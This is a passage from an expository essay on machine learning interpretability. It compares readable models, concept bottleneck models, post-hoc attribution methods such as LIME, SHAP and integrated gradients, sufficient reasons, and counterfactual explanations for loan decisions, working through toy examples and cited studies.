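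When the original team removed the size limit and the whole-number requirement, they got a model that ranked patients better, with an AUC of 0.837, but it had 21 inputs and was too complicated to use by hand. Careful optimisation also mattered. A standard method under the same limits ranked patients as well as RiskSLIM did, but its predicted risks were off by 8.9% on average.

This is stronger evidence for readable models than the asthma story because it includes a test on new patients at several hospitals. But the evidence concerns the accuracy of the predictions, and neither study tested whether patients fared better when doctors used the card. The card also relies on trained reviewers to first decide whether a recording contains brief rhythmic discharges, and the points don't show how they reached that decision.

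### What a readable model leaves out

Decision trees are an interpretable type of model, but one with hundreds of leaves is too large for anyone to understand as a whole. A well-balanced tree with 256 leaves needs only eight questions for each applicant, so every applicant could follow the path to their own decision. A regulator checking how the lender treats everyone would have to read all 256 paths. Rudin acknowledges this difference between a large model and a small explanation of one case. As a rough guide to size, she cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance* limited its rules for assessing injured children to fewer than 10 steps, so that staff could apply them in real time.

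Even a small tree can give misleading reasons. *No silver bullet* points out that the path to a decision may contain facts that the decision didn't need. For example, a lender's tree might refuse an applicant by the path "ordinary income, low debt, missed payments". This makes low debt look like a reason for refusal, although ordinary income and missed payments guarantee a refusal whatever the debt. Asking about missed payments before debt corrects this path, but then an applicant refused for ordinary income and high debt may see a clean payment record listed among the reasons.

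*No silver bullet* concludes that even interpretable models need explanations, which should give the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision. This only slightly weakens Rudin's claim that the model is its own explanation, because software can quickly compute these explanations for trees and rule lists, and anyone can check them against the published model.

People can miss a model's mistakes even when the model is readable. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and some participants saw how it calculated the price while others saw only the result. People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were better at predicting its outputs, but they followed its advice no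 more closely. When the model badly mispriced an unusual apartment, people who could see its workings were worse at correcting the mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

The participants were members of the public who considered one apartment after another, whereas the pneumonia team included doctors who discussed a suspicious rule at a project meeting before any patient depended on it. Readability may therefore help experts who review a model before its release more than it helps busy people who consult it case by case. If so, printing the formula beside each prediction is a poor substitute for expert review before release.

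Some developers use readable rules only for the easier cases. In these hybrid models, a rule list decides the cases it covers and passes the rest to an opaque model. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, reproduce a hybrid that predicts reoffending. One of its rules predicts no new offence for people aged 30 or over with no prior crimes. None of its three rules covers anyone under 24, so the opaque model decides all of those cases. In their own experiments, some demographic groups received readable decisions much less often than others. Limiting this gap reduced accuracy only slightly for the hybrids that an exact search can optimise.

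### Concepts for images and text

The seizure card works because people first turn a recording into a few facts. Photographs and articles must also be turned into facts before a short rule can use them. Rudin supports one approach in which a neural network compares parts of a picture with stored parts of its training pictures. To identify a sparrow, it might match the head and throat to those of known sparrows and add up the similarities. These matches are part of the calculation, not an explanation added later. People may still not know why the network rates two throats as similar.

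A concept bottleneck model bases its predictions on named concepts. Given a picture of a bird, a neural network scores each concept, such as "black wings" or "hooked beak", between 0 and 1. A second, simpler stage predicts the species from those scores. Developers train the model on pictures that people or other models have labelled with both concepts and species. Users can also correct the scores. A radiologist who sees bone spurs on an X-ray can set "bone spurs" to 1, and the second stage will calculate a new diagnosis.

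The design also works for text. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) sorted news articles into categories using their abstracts and photographs. A basic version with a bottleneck was 98.1% accurate, compared with 98.5% for the same underlying model without one.

The scores may contain information that their labels don't mention, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a lender's network reads applicants' letters and scores the concept "steady job". It gives 0.91 to people with steady jobs who live in rich areas, and 0.94 to those who live in poor areas. The second stage can learn to treat the two scores differently. A reader of the explanation sees only that both groups have steady jobs, although the decision depends partly on where they live. Training can encourage this because the hidden information makes the predictions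 more accurate.

Researchers define leakage as occurring when the network's score for a concept contains more information about the final answer than the concept's true label does. A score can also leak by containing extra information about other concepts. Moreau and colleagues penalized the first kind of leakage during training. They also replaced the second stage's single weight per concept with a curve, much as an additive model does, and reported the best balance of accuracy, correct concepts and low leakage among the methods they compared.

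High accuracy does not show that a model's concepts mean what their names suggest. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied concept layers that developers add to a finished network. They found that even random, meaningless "concepts" could reach competitive accuracy, because enough random combinations of a network's internal signals preserve most of the information in those signals. Even without leakage, concepts can go wrong if developers teach them using pictures that look unlike those the network will later see, or labels from another AI model that makes consistent mistakes, such as always reporting "sky" and "clouds" together.

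### Whether leakage does harm

Most researchers in this area treat leakage as a defect to eliminate, but Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that a useful model often needs it, because lists of concepts are rarely complete. For example, a model can't reliably recognise reptiles if its list omits "scales".

He compared two models for identifying birds, each with only 22 labelled concepts. One allowed almost no leakage and was 47.6% accurate, while the other had 500 additional unlabelled signals and was 73.3% accurate. Both detected the labelled concepts about equally well and relied on them in similar ways. For each species, he listed the five signals with the largest weights in each model, and the two lists shared 4.3 signals on average. By comparison, two low-leakage models that differed only in their random starting points shared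 about 4.5.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage is benign when it meets two conditions: the extra signals supply what the named concepts lack, and the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that a user changes when correcting that concept. He adds that a low-leakage model with an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain its predictions either. But the low-leakage model's concepts do account for the species it predicts, even if they omit much of what distinguishes one bird from another. The leaky model is far more accurate, but its predictions depend partly on signals that have no name. It is therefore the better choice for a user who wants the right species, but not for one who needs a complete list of reasons.

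Later work, some of it his own, has cast doubt on his claim about corrections. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proves that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting his two conditions and still get much worse when a user corrects a concept. The second stage may have learned to compensate for the network's usual mistakes, so correcting one can make its output worse.

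They then trained bird models on 80 different sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. The training method that Espinosa Zarlenga had recommended worked well once every concept was correct, but in 91.2% of the sequences the model's average error was at some point higher than with no corrections. A new penalty for corrections that increase the error reduced this share to 51.4% and made the worst setbacks about 93% smaller, with almost no change in accuracy. A radiologist is more likely to correct one or two concepts than all 50, so the error after partial correction is what matters in practice.

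## The case for explaining an opaque model after the fact

A hospital that has bought a diagnostic system, or a bank that has relied on the same scoring model for years, may be unable to replace it with a points card. It can still explain the model's decisions afterwards, which researchers call post-hoc explanation. Many of the methods need only the model's inputs and outputs, so the same software works on a neural network, a collection of a thousand decision trees or a vendor's secret formula, as long as the vendor allows enough queries. The bank keeps whatever accuracy the opaque model has, and if it later buys a better model, it can explain that one in the same way.

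The explanation also only has to be right about the case at hand. Rudin's argument that a perfectly faithful explanation would be identical to the original model applies to an explanation of everything the model does. A lender explaining a single refusal could say, "Your income was not high and your debt was not low, and we refuse everyone in that position." That is completely accurate, even though it leaves out how the lender treats everyone else. Leaving out the other cases shortens the explanation only a little when the rule uses three facts, but it could shorten it a lot when a model uses hundreds.

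Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, concede that these explanations only approximate how a model reaches its outputs. Like Zerilli and colleagues, they reply that human explanations have the same weakness. They prefer to judge explanations by what people can do with them. In one experiment they cite, radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the AI system's output came with a heat map of the areas that had influenced it. The radiologists were more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong.

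Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge experiments with opposite results. In one, explanations sometimes made people more inclined to accept a system's output uncritically. In another, people sometimes did worse with explanations than without them. But readable models have had mixed results too, as the experiments with apartment prices showed, so this evidence doesn't clearly favour either approach.

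An explanation won't help a refused applicant if it attributes the refusal to a fact the model didn't use. An after-the-fact explanation may avoid this error, depending on how the software finds the facts it reports.

### LIME: a simple model around one case

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour around a single case. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced it in 2016. It has four steps:

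1. Make many altered copies of the case by changing some of its inputs.
2. Run the opaque model on each copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original case.
4. Fit a small linear model to the weighted outputs, and report its coefficients as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

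where f is the opaque model, z runs over the altered copies, π(z) is the weight for closeness, and Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the number of inputs g uses.

There are only eight loan profiles, so LIME can use them all. Suppose the refused applicant's own profile has a weight of 1, and each changed fact divides the weight by four. Without a penalty for size, the best linear model is

approval score = 0.06 + 0.84 if income is high + 0.64 if debt is low − 0.16 if there are missed payments

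The applicant scores 0.06, close to the true output of 0. With high income the score would be 0.90, and with low debt 0.70, though the true output in both cases is 1. The fit is rough, but the two large coefficients belong to the two facts that caused the refusal. A penalty that allowed only two inputs would remove missed payments.

The coefficients depend heavily on how closeness to the applicant's profile is weighted. If all eight profiles have the same weight, the coefficients become 0.75, 0.25 and −0.25, and missed payments look as important as debt. If each changed fact divides a profile's weight by a hundred, they are 0.99, 0.98 and −0.01. The second weighting suits this applicant, but it is close to changing one fact at a time, so it can miss the effects of changing several facts together.

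### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Researchers later applied it to models by treating the inputs as the players and the output as the proceeds. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, software for doing this, in 2017, and their paper had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025.

The calculation starts by holding some inputs at the applicant's values, letting the rest vary, and averaging the output. Suppose each of the lender's three facts is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the others. An output of 1 means approval and 0 means refusal, so each average is an approval rate.

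| Facts fixed at the applicant's values | Average approval rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.625 |
| Ordinary income | 0.25 |
| High debt | 0.5 |
| No missed payments | 0.75 |
| Ordinary income, high debt | 0 |
| Ordinary income, no missed payments | 0.5 |
| High debt, no missed payments | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 |

Now imagine learning the applicant's facts one at a time. Each new fact moves the average up or down, and the size of the move depends on which facts came before. The Shapley value of a fact is its average move over every possible order. For input i among n inputs, the formula is

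φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the average from the table. With three inputs, the moves from an empty set and from a set of two each have a weight of 1/3, and the two moves from a set of one each have a weight of 1/6.

| Fact | Learned first (1/3) | Learned second (1/6 each) | Learned last (1/3) | Shapley value |
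|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary income | −0.375 | −0.5 after debt; −0.25 after missed payments | −0.5 | −0.417 |
| High debt | −0.125 | −0.25 after income; −0.25 after missed payments | −0.5 | −0.292 |
| No missed payments | +0.125 | +0.25 after income; 0 after debt | 0 | +0.083 |

The three values sum to −0.625, the difference between the applicant's output of 0 and the average of 0.625. Shapley values always add up this way. Interchangeable inputs also get equal values, and an input that never changes the output gets zero. When two models are added together, each input's value is the sum of its values in the two models. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that no other attribution method has all four properties.

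Real inputs are rarely independent, so the lender has to decide how to vary the inputs that aren't held fixed. One option is to draw their values only from applicants who resemble this one on the fixed inputs. But an input the model doesn't use is then no longer guaranteed a score of zero. The premium bank card, which only high earners hold, would get a share of the refusal because knowing that an applicant has no card lowers the expected approval rate. The other option is to draw each value independently of the others, which preserves the guarantee but can create applicants who don't exist, such as a low earner with the card.

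The calculation also grows quickly, because every additional input doubles the number of possible sets. Three inputs have eight. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the usual shortcut, KernelSHAP, which samples some of the sets and fits a weighted linear model to the results. LIME works similarly, but its weights come from a user's idea of closeness instead of Shapley's formula.

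SHAP's estimates can rank a model's inputs in the wrong order. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared SHAP's rankings with exact ones in 3,200 cases, using models with six to ten yes-or-no inputs. SHAP ranked every pair of inputs correctly in only 3.5% of cases.

An attribution also describes one model, not the world that the model predicts. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) trained several kinds of model on 10,000 simulated credit scores. All had low error, but some had larger SHAP values for late payments than for the share of available credit in use, and others had the reverse. Li treats this as evidence against relying on any single explanation. It may instead mean that the models work slightly differently and that SHAP described each one correctly. Either way, a lender has to explain the model that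 made the decision, and shouldn't present the result as a fact about borrowers.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is a faster method for neural networks and other models whose output changes smoothly. The user chooses a baseline, such as an all-black image, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual case. The attribution for each input is

(actual value − baseline value) × average slope of the output with respect to that input along the line

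Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) note in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that these attributions, like SHAP's, sum to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output. But they also prove that methods of this kind can do no better than guessing on some questions about a model.

The lender's rule jumps from refuse to approve, so it has no slopes. A smooth formula can replace it. Let i be 1 for high income, d be 1 for low debt and m be 1 for missed payments, with each 0 otherwise. The formula i + (1 − i) × d × (1 − m) matches the rule on all eight profiles and also accepts values between 0 and 1. If the baseline is someone with high income, low debt and no missed payments, the refused applicant's attributions are −0.5 for income, −0.5 for debt and 0 for missed payments.

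The attributions depend heavily on the baseline. The lender also approves people with high income, low debt and some missed payments. If such a person is the baseline, the attributions become −0.83, −0.33 and +0.17. Both sets of attributions are correct, but they compare the applicant with different people, so a reader who doesn't know the baseline can't tell what the numbers mean.

### Sufficient reasons

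A sufficient reason is a set of input values that together guarantee the output, whatever the other inputs are. Removing any value from the set would break the guarantee. Researchers who explain models with formal logic call this an abductive explanation. For the refused applicant, "income not high and debt not low" is a sufficient reason. Neither fact is enough alone, because changing either would have reversed the decision.

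Some decisions have more than one sufficient reason. If the applicant had also missed payments, ordinary income and high debt would still guarantee a refusal, but so would ordinary income and missed payments. Someone who was told only the first reason might pay off the debt and be refused again.

A sufficient reason is a rule about the model, such as "the model rejects every applicant with ordinary income and high debt." Unlike an attribution, it contains no numbers to interpret, and a single approved applicant with ordinary income and high debt would prove it false. It doesn't show how close a rejected applicant came to approval, or whether income or debt would be easier to change.

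### An irrelevant fact with a share of the decision

Huang and Marques-Silva call an input "irrelevant" to a decision if it appears in none of the decision's sufficient reasons. The clean payment record is irrelevant to the refusal in this sense, yet its Shapley value is +0.083. They consider such results provably misleading, because researchers had recommended Shapley values on the grounds that an input without influence gets zero. Huang and Marques-Silva searched rules with three and four yes-or-no inputs and found that such results were fairly common.

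The refused applicant's clean record neither softened the refusal nor brought an approval closer, because with that income and debt the output would have been 0 in any case. A defender of the record's positive score could say that the record counted in the applicant's favour, but not enough. The same two researchers reject this defence in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), because an irrelevant input is never necessary either to keep a decision or to change it.

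A better defence is that the Shapley value of +0.083 correctly measures how much learning of a clean payment record raises the expected approval rate, averaged over the orders in which someone might learn the facts. The payment record changes the expected rate in only two cases, when it is the first fact learned and when it comes straight after income, with the applicant's debt still unknown in both. Once the debt is known to be high, the payment record adds nothing.

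The zero rule doesn't contradict this, since it covers only inputs that never change any decision, and the payment record decides the outcome for people with ordinary income and low debt. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, similarly distinguish an input that a model never uses from one that makes no difference near a particular case. They argue that no definition of importance is universally correct, and that users should choose a method to suit their question. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanations to statistics, which people can compute correctly and still misread.

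This defence works for the number itself, but less well for how people use it. SHAP's users commonly rank inputs by the size of their SHAP values and take the top few as the reasons. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example in which this goes badly wrong. A model has two yes-or-no inputs. If the first is yes, the output is 1 regardless of the second. If the first is no, the output is 1.5 when the second is yes and −0.5 when it is no.

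When both inputs are yes, the first guarantees an output of 1 and the second makes no difference, yet their Shapley values are 0 and 0.25, respectively. Learning the first input raises the average output from 0.75 to 1 if it is learned before the second, and lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if it is learned after, so the two changes cancel. Létoffé and colleagues have constructed similar examples for models with smoothly changing outputs, so the problem isn't limited to yes-or-no rules.

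The critics are right that SHAP doesn't reliably tell a refused applicant why the model refused the application. A lender that listed only the facts with negative Shapley values would correctly name income and debt for this applicant, but the method doesn't guarantee that this will work for the next one. SHAP is better suited to an analyst who wants to know what separates an applicant's score from the average, provided the analyst doesn't treat the answer as a list of causes.

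Létoffé and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps Shapley's formula but replaces the averages with 1 for a set of facts that guarantees the decision and 0 for a set that doesn't. For the refused applicant, income and debt then score 0.5 each and missed payments score 0. Irrelevant facts now always score 0, but the scores no longer show whether a fact counted for or against the decision.

Létoffé and colleagues compared how their software, nuSHAP, and SHAP rank the top inputs on 11 datasets, scoring agreement from 0 to 1. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the rankings. That is too strong for the simplest datasets, since average agreement was 0.84 on one of them, but it was 0.05 on another and zero for images of handwritten digits. Low agreement shows that the choice of method matters in practice, but it can't show which ranking is better, because the two methods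 measure different things.

### What a guarantee costs

To find a sufficient reason, software usually starts with all inputs fixed at their actual values and then releases them one by one. After each release, a program called a verifier tries to prove that no values of the released inputs can change the output. If the proof succeeds, the input stays released. Otherwise, the software fixes it again.

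In the loan example, the software first lets missed payments vary, and the loan is still refused in every case. When it lets debt vary too, low debt and a clean record would lead to an approval, so it fixes debt again. It then lets income vary instead, finds that the decision can change, and fixes income again. These three checks leave the sufficient reason "ordinary income and high debt".

These checks are quick for decision trees and several other simple kinds of model, but hard for large collections of trees and for neural networks. Proving that an input is irrelevant can be harder than finding one sufficient reason, because the input must be absent from every sufficient reason, and the number of sufficient reasons can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

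*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reduces the work by first replacing a neural network with a smaller one, built so that any sufficient reason for the small network also holds for the original. The reason may include more inputs than necessary, so the method gradually restores detail to the network and removes the unneeded inputs. Even so, the paper describes scale as a major remaining challenge.

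In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) release many pixels at once, using quick estimates of how far a network's output could move. Testing each pixel alone isn't enough, because two pixels may be harmless separately but change the answer together. An exact verifier then checks the remaining pixels. They tested the method on small networks that recognise handwritten digits and traffic signs, and compared it with VERIX+, the leading earlier method.

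| Network | VERIX+: inputs in the reason, time | FAME with VERIX+: inputs in the reason, time |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280, 14 seconds | 224, 14 seconds |
| Digits, convolutional | 160, 57 seconds | 114, 34 seconds |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313, 56 seconds | 333, 9 seconds |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338, 185 seconds | 322, 138 seconds |

These times, on a laptop-class processor, are short enough for someone investigating a single decision. But the guarantee covers only tiny changes to the image, of at most 0.05 in each pixel's value for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. A similar guarantee for a loan refusal would show that a slightly higher income wouldn't change the decision, but not whether doubling it would.

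The answers are also hard to read. A digit image has 784 pixels, and a list of 114 that together guarantee the answer "7" doesn't tell anyone what the network recognised. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced sufficient reasons for a deeper network that classifies small colour photographs. They believe they were the first to do this for such a complex design, but language models are far larger.

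For models that a verifier can't handle, nuSHAP checks a sample of cases instead of every possible one. If every sampled applicant with ordinary income and high debt was refused, it treats those two facts as a sufficient reason for refusal. This method is fast and works on any model, but a single applicant outside the sample could prove its conclusion wrong. Sampling therefore gives up the main advantage that sufficient reasons have over LIME and SHAP.

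### Models that produce attributions as they predict

Some recent models calculate attributions as part of the prediction, so no separate software has to reconstruct them. In *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, Sena and Azevedo (2026) trained one such model, ShapPFN, on 256,000 artificial datasets so that it can make predictions from a new table of data without further training. The network outputs a starting value and one contribution for each input. It adds these up and, for a yes-or-no question, converts the total into a probability.

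A network could divide the same total among its inputs in many ways, so the contributions in a sum of this kind aren't automatically Shapley values. During training, Sena and Azevedo therefore hid random sets of inputs by replacing them with values from other rows. They penalised the network whenever its average output differed from the starting value plus the contributions of the inputs still visible.

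The penalty reduced accuracy little, if at all. ShapPFN's average AUC was 0.848, the same as a similar network without attributions, though the best model in the comparison reached 0.872. Its contributions closely matched KernelSHAP's, with an R² of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match. Computing them took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP. When Sena and Azevedo left out the penalty, the R² fell to 0.18, even though the contributions still added up to the output.

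This agreement shows that ShapPFN can supply SHAP's numbers almost instantly, so a loan officer could see them while talking with an applicant. Speed doesn't make the numbers a better answer to the applicant's question, because even a network that reproduced SHAP perfectly would still give the clean payment record a share of the refusal. KernelSHAP's slowness limited the comparison to 14 datasets with few inputs, which did not include the benchmark's dataset of 1,000 credit applicants.

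The sum also doesn't make ShapPFN an interpretable model. In an additive model, a person can inspect a separate curve for income. ShapPFN calculates the contribution of income after its network has combined information from all the inputs and from the other rows of the table. Two applicants with the same income can therefore get different contributions for it, and the sum doesn't show why.

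## The case for telling people what would have changed the decision

An attribution gives a refused loan applicant a number for each fact, but the applicant may care more about what would have led to an approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people this in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and adds that it would have offered the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. The applicant learns how the decision depended on the facts in the file without having to know how the model works.

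Such explanations aim to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. The £45,000 figure shows applicants that income mattered. An applicant who earns £46,000 can tell from it that the lender has the wrong number, and other applicants can use it as a target. The lender can use any kind of model and keep it secret. Wachter and colleagues propose giving counterfactual explanations for approvals as well as refusals, even when a person helped make the decision.

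### Searching for the nearest approval

To find a counterfactual, software starts from the applicant's inputs, x, and looks for a changed version, x′, that gets the desired output, y′, while staying as close to x as possible. It minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model and d measures the distance between the two sets of inputs. The software raises λ step by step, which makes the first term count for more, until the model's output is close enough to y′.

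The distance needs a common scale for pounds, years and everything else. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, the distance from the median within which half of the people in the data fall. If half of all applicants have incomes within £10,000 of the median, a rise of £15,000 counts as 1.5. Adding up absolute differences tends to produce answers that change only a few inputs, whereas squared differences favour small changes to many.

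The answers depend on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score, then searched for changes that would have led to an average prediction. When they measured distance by squared, unscaled differences, one answer required a previous grade average of −1.6. With the scaled distance, the answers made sense, and some revealed the model's use of race. A black student with an exam score of 28 would have got an average prediction with a score of 33.5 and a record that listed them as white.

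That answer shows that the network's prediction for this student depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race didn't affect the prediction. The same network made the predictions for white students, and none of their final counterfactuals changed their race.

Later researchers have added to the requirements, and most now want a counterfactual to have five properties:

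- Validity: the model really does give the other decision for the changed inputs.
- Closeness: the total change is small.
- Sparsity: only a few inputs change.
- Plausibility: the changed profile resembles those of real people who got the desired decision. This differs from the plausibility of an explanation, which is how convincing people find it.
- Actionability: the person could actually make the change.

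### Two ways to reverse one refusal

The lender can truthfully tell the applicant with ordinary income, high debt and no missed payments either "We would have approved you if your income had been high" or "We would have approved you if your debt had been low." Each statement changes one fact, and anyone who can query the model can confirm it with a single test. LIME's coefficients for the same refusal depended on how the user weighted the altered copies, but the truth of these statements does not.

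The approvals they describe are not equally secure, however. A high earner gets the loan whatever else is in the file, but an applicant with ordinary income and low debt gets it only if the payment record is clean. Someone with ordinary income who misses a payment while straining to pay off debt will therefore be refused again. The counterfactual gives no warning of this because it assumes that every fact it omits stays the same. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe a similar problem. Someone told to earn more and owe less may change jobs, unaware that the model also counts length of employment.

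A lender could add that it would have refused this applicant even if they had missed payments. Researchers call this a semifactual, a change that leaves the decision the same. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (Galwaduge and Samarabandu, 2026) treats semifactuals as a complement to counterfactuals. The applicant would correctly learn that their payment record made no difference to the refusal. But the semifactual would be harmful as advice, because the payment record becomes decisive once the debt is low.

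For an applicant who has also missed payments, a single sufficient reason could wrongly suggest that paying off the debt was enough. A valid counterfactual can't mislead the applicant in this way because it must describe changes that would reverse the decision, which here are either a high income, or low debt together with a clean payment record.

### Who chooses the counterfactual

When several changes would reverse a decision, the lender has to choose which to mention, and using a distance formula doesn't make that choice neutral. Barocas and colleagues imagine two lenders whose data lead one to treat $5,000 of income as equivalent to a year in the same job, and the other to treat $10,000 that way. Suppose an applicant could get credit from either lender by earning $8,000 more or by staying in the job for another year. The first lender's software would recommend staying, because the raise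 counts as 1.6 years, while the second's would recommend the raise, because it counts as only 0.8.

Neither scale measures how difficult or expensive the change would be for the applicant, which varies from person to person. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender offering loans at different interest rates could describe the change that would qualify someone for the rate most profitable to the lender. The applicant might never learn that a different change would have led to a cheaper loan.

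Wachter and colleagues respond by proposing that the lender offer several counterfactuals, so the applicant can pick the easiest change to make. The software can find them by starting its search from different random points. Barocas and colleagues reply that a lender that gives out enough counterfactuals, or lets applicants try out changes on a website, will eventually reveal its model. This is a problem for a lender that wants to keep its model secret, but hardly for applicants. Rudin would have the lender publish a readable model from the start.

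The lender could instead learn enough about each applicant to choose well. It would need to know about their health, family and plans, so applicants would lose privacy to get advice meant to give them more control over their lives. People do give lawyers such information, but lawyers, unlike lenders, must act in their clients' interests.

Looking for changes that an applicant could easily make can also hide the most important reason for a decision. If a model refused someone largely because of race, advice to reduce debt might be valid and useful but still leave the applicant believing that the refusal was within their control. An applicant who is deciding whether to sue needs to know that race, which they can't change, affected the decision.

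### Advice that people can't follow

Software can recommend impossible changes if it has no information about how the world works. Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, give the examples of telling a job applicant to become younger or to get a degree within two months. During its search, their software penalizes recommendations that lower a person's age or that raise education without raising age. It also penalizes recommendations that change many inputs or produce a profile far from those of other people. A separate algorithm infers looser links between inputs from the data.

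Rules like these rule out absurd advice, but inputs also affect each other in ways that are harder to write down. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a model uses income and length of employment. An applicant told to earn $5,000 more could take a better-paid job, but this would reset their length of employment and might lead to another refusal. Waiting for a raise at the current job would increase both, so a raise of less than $5,000 might be enough.

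Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out such causal links, arguing that accurate causal models are difficult to build and explain, and that counterfactuals are useful without them, particularly for finding errors in a file. This is convincing for errors, because a clerk who mistypes someone's income changes nothing else in the file. It is much less convincing for advice, because the causal links affect what happens when people follow it.

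Even a lender that wants to account for causal links between an applicant's circumstances may not be able to tell which way they run. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) describes a mortgage applicant whose savings and debt are connected. The data fit equally well with savings reducing debt and with debt preventing saving. The advice that takes the least effort under each assumption fails if the other is true. Advice to change both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works either way.

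Their software looks for advice that succeeds under every causal diagram consistent with the data. They tested it on 1,000 simulated people with 20 linked inputs, where the true causes were known. It found advice for 341 people, and the advice worked for 251 of them (74%). When they required success under only some of the diagrams, it found advice for 436 people, but the advice worked for only 184 (42%). A lender judged by how many refused applicants get advice would choose the second version, even though its advice works for fewer people.

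### What happens when the model changes

Lenders regularly retrain their models, for instance after a recession, so an applicant may spend a year reducing debt only to find that the threshold has moved. The advice itself can cause this if so many borrowers follow it that the old patterns in the data no longer hold. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues reply that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. An applicant who makes the recommended change would get the loan, whatever the current model predicts.

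A lender might instead recommend a change large enough to survive retraining, an approach known as robust recourse. ("Recourse" is the general term for advice on reversing a decision.) Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change*, assume that the new model's weights will lie within a distance α of the old ones. Their software looks for the x′ that minimises

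the largest value, over all such models, of [loss(x′) + λ × distance(x, x′)]

where the loss is larger the further the model is from approving x′. They call the minimised quantity the "price" of the advice. It combines the risk of another refusal with the effort the applicant has to make, so it isn't an amount of money.

This is hard to minimise directly, but Kyaw and colleagues found a shortcut for simple models. If the total change in the weights is limited, the most harmful new model differs from the original in only one weight, which moves up or down by the full amount allowed. The software therefore solves two easy problems for each input and keeps the answer with the lowest price. Kyaw and colleagues compared the results with those of ROAR, the first method for robust recourse, using logistic regression models of German credit applicants and Californian small-business loans. The prices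 below are for λ = 0.1.

| Data | Allowed change in the model (α) | Price, new method | Price, ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| German credit | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.03 |
| Small-business loans | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Small-business loans | 0.5 | 0.32 | 1.25 |

Protecting against a change five times as large raised the new method's price by only 25% on the German data and 19% on the business loans. The price of robust advice had therefore seemed high partly because older software searched badly. The new method is proven to find the best answer only for logistic regression and similar models. For a neural network, the software first fits a linear model around the applicant, as LIME does, and the guarantee no longer holds.

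With a promise, the lender also bears the risk that its old model was wrong. Robust advice puts the burden on the applicant, who has to save more or borrow less than today's model requires and still has no protection if the model changes by more than α.

Advice can fail even if the model stays the same. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have stayed for five or more. Someone advised to stay longer could stay too long and end up in the less favoured group. Lenders can prevent this by restricting the model so that increasing a favourable factor never lowers an applicant's score. This is one of the restrictions Rudin recommends for interpretable models.

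### Counterfactuals that exploit a flaw

Changing a picture so slightly that people barely notice can make an image-recognition network misclassify it. Searching for such a picture, called an adversarial example, is nearly the same as searching for a counterfactual, since both involve finding the smallest change that alters the output. A credit model might similarly approve an applicant after tiny changes to several inputs that make the applicant no more likely to repay.

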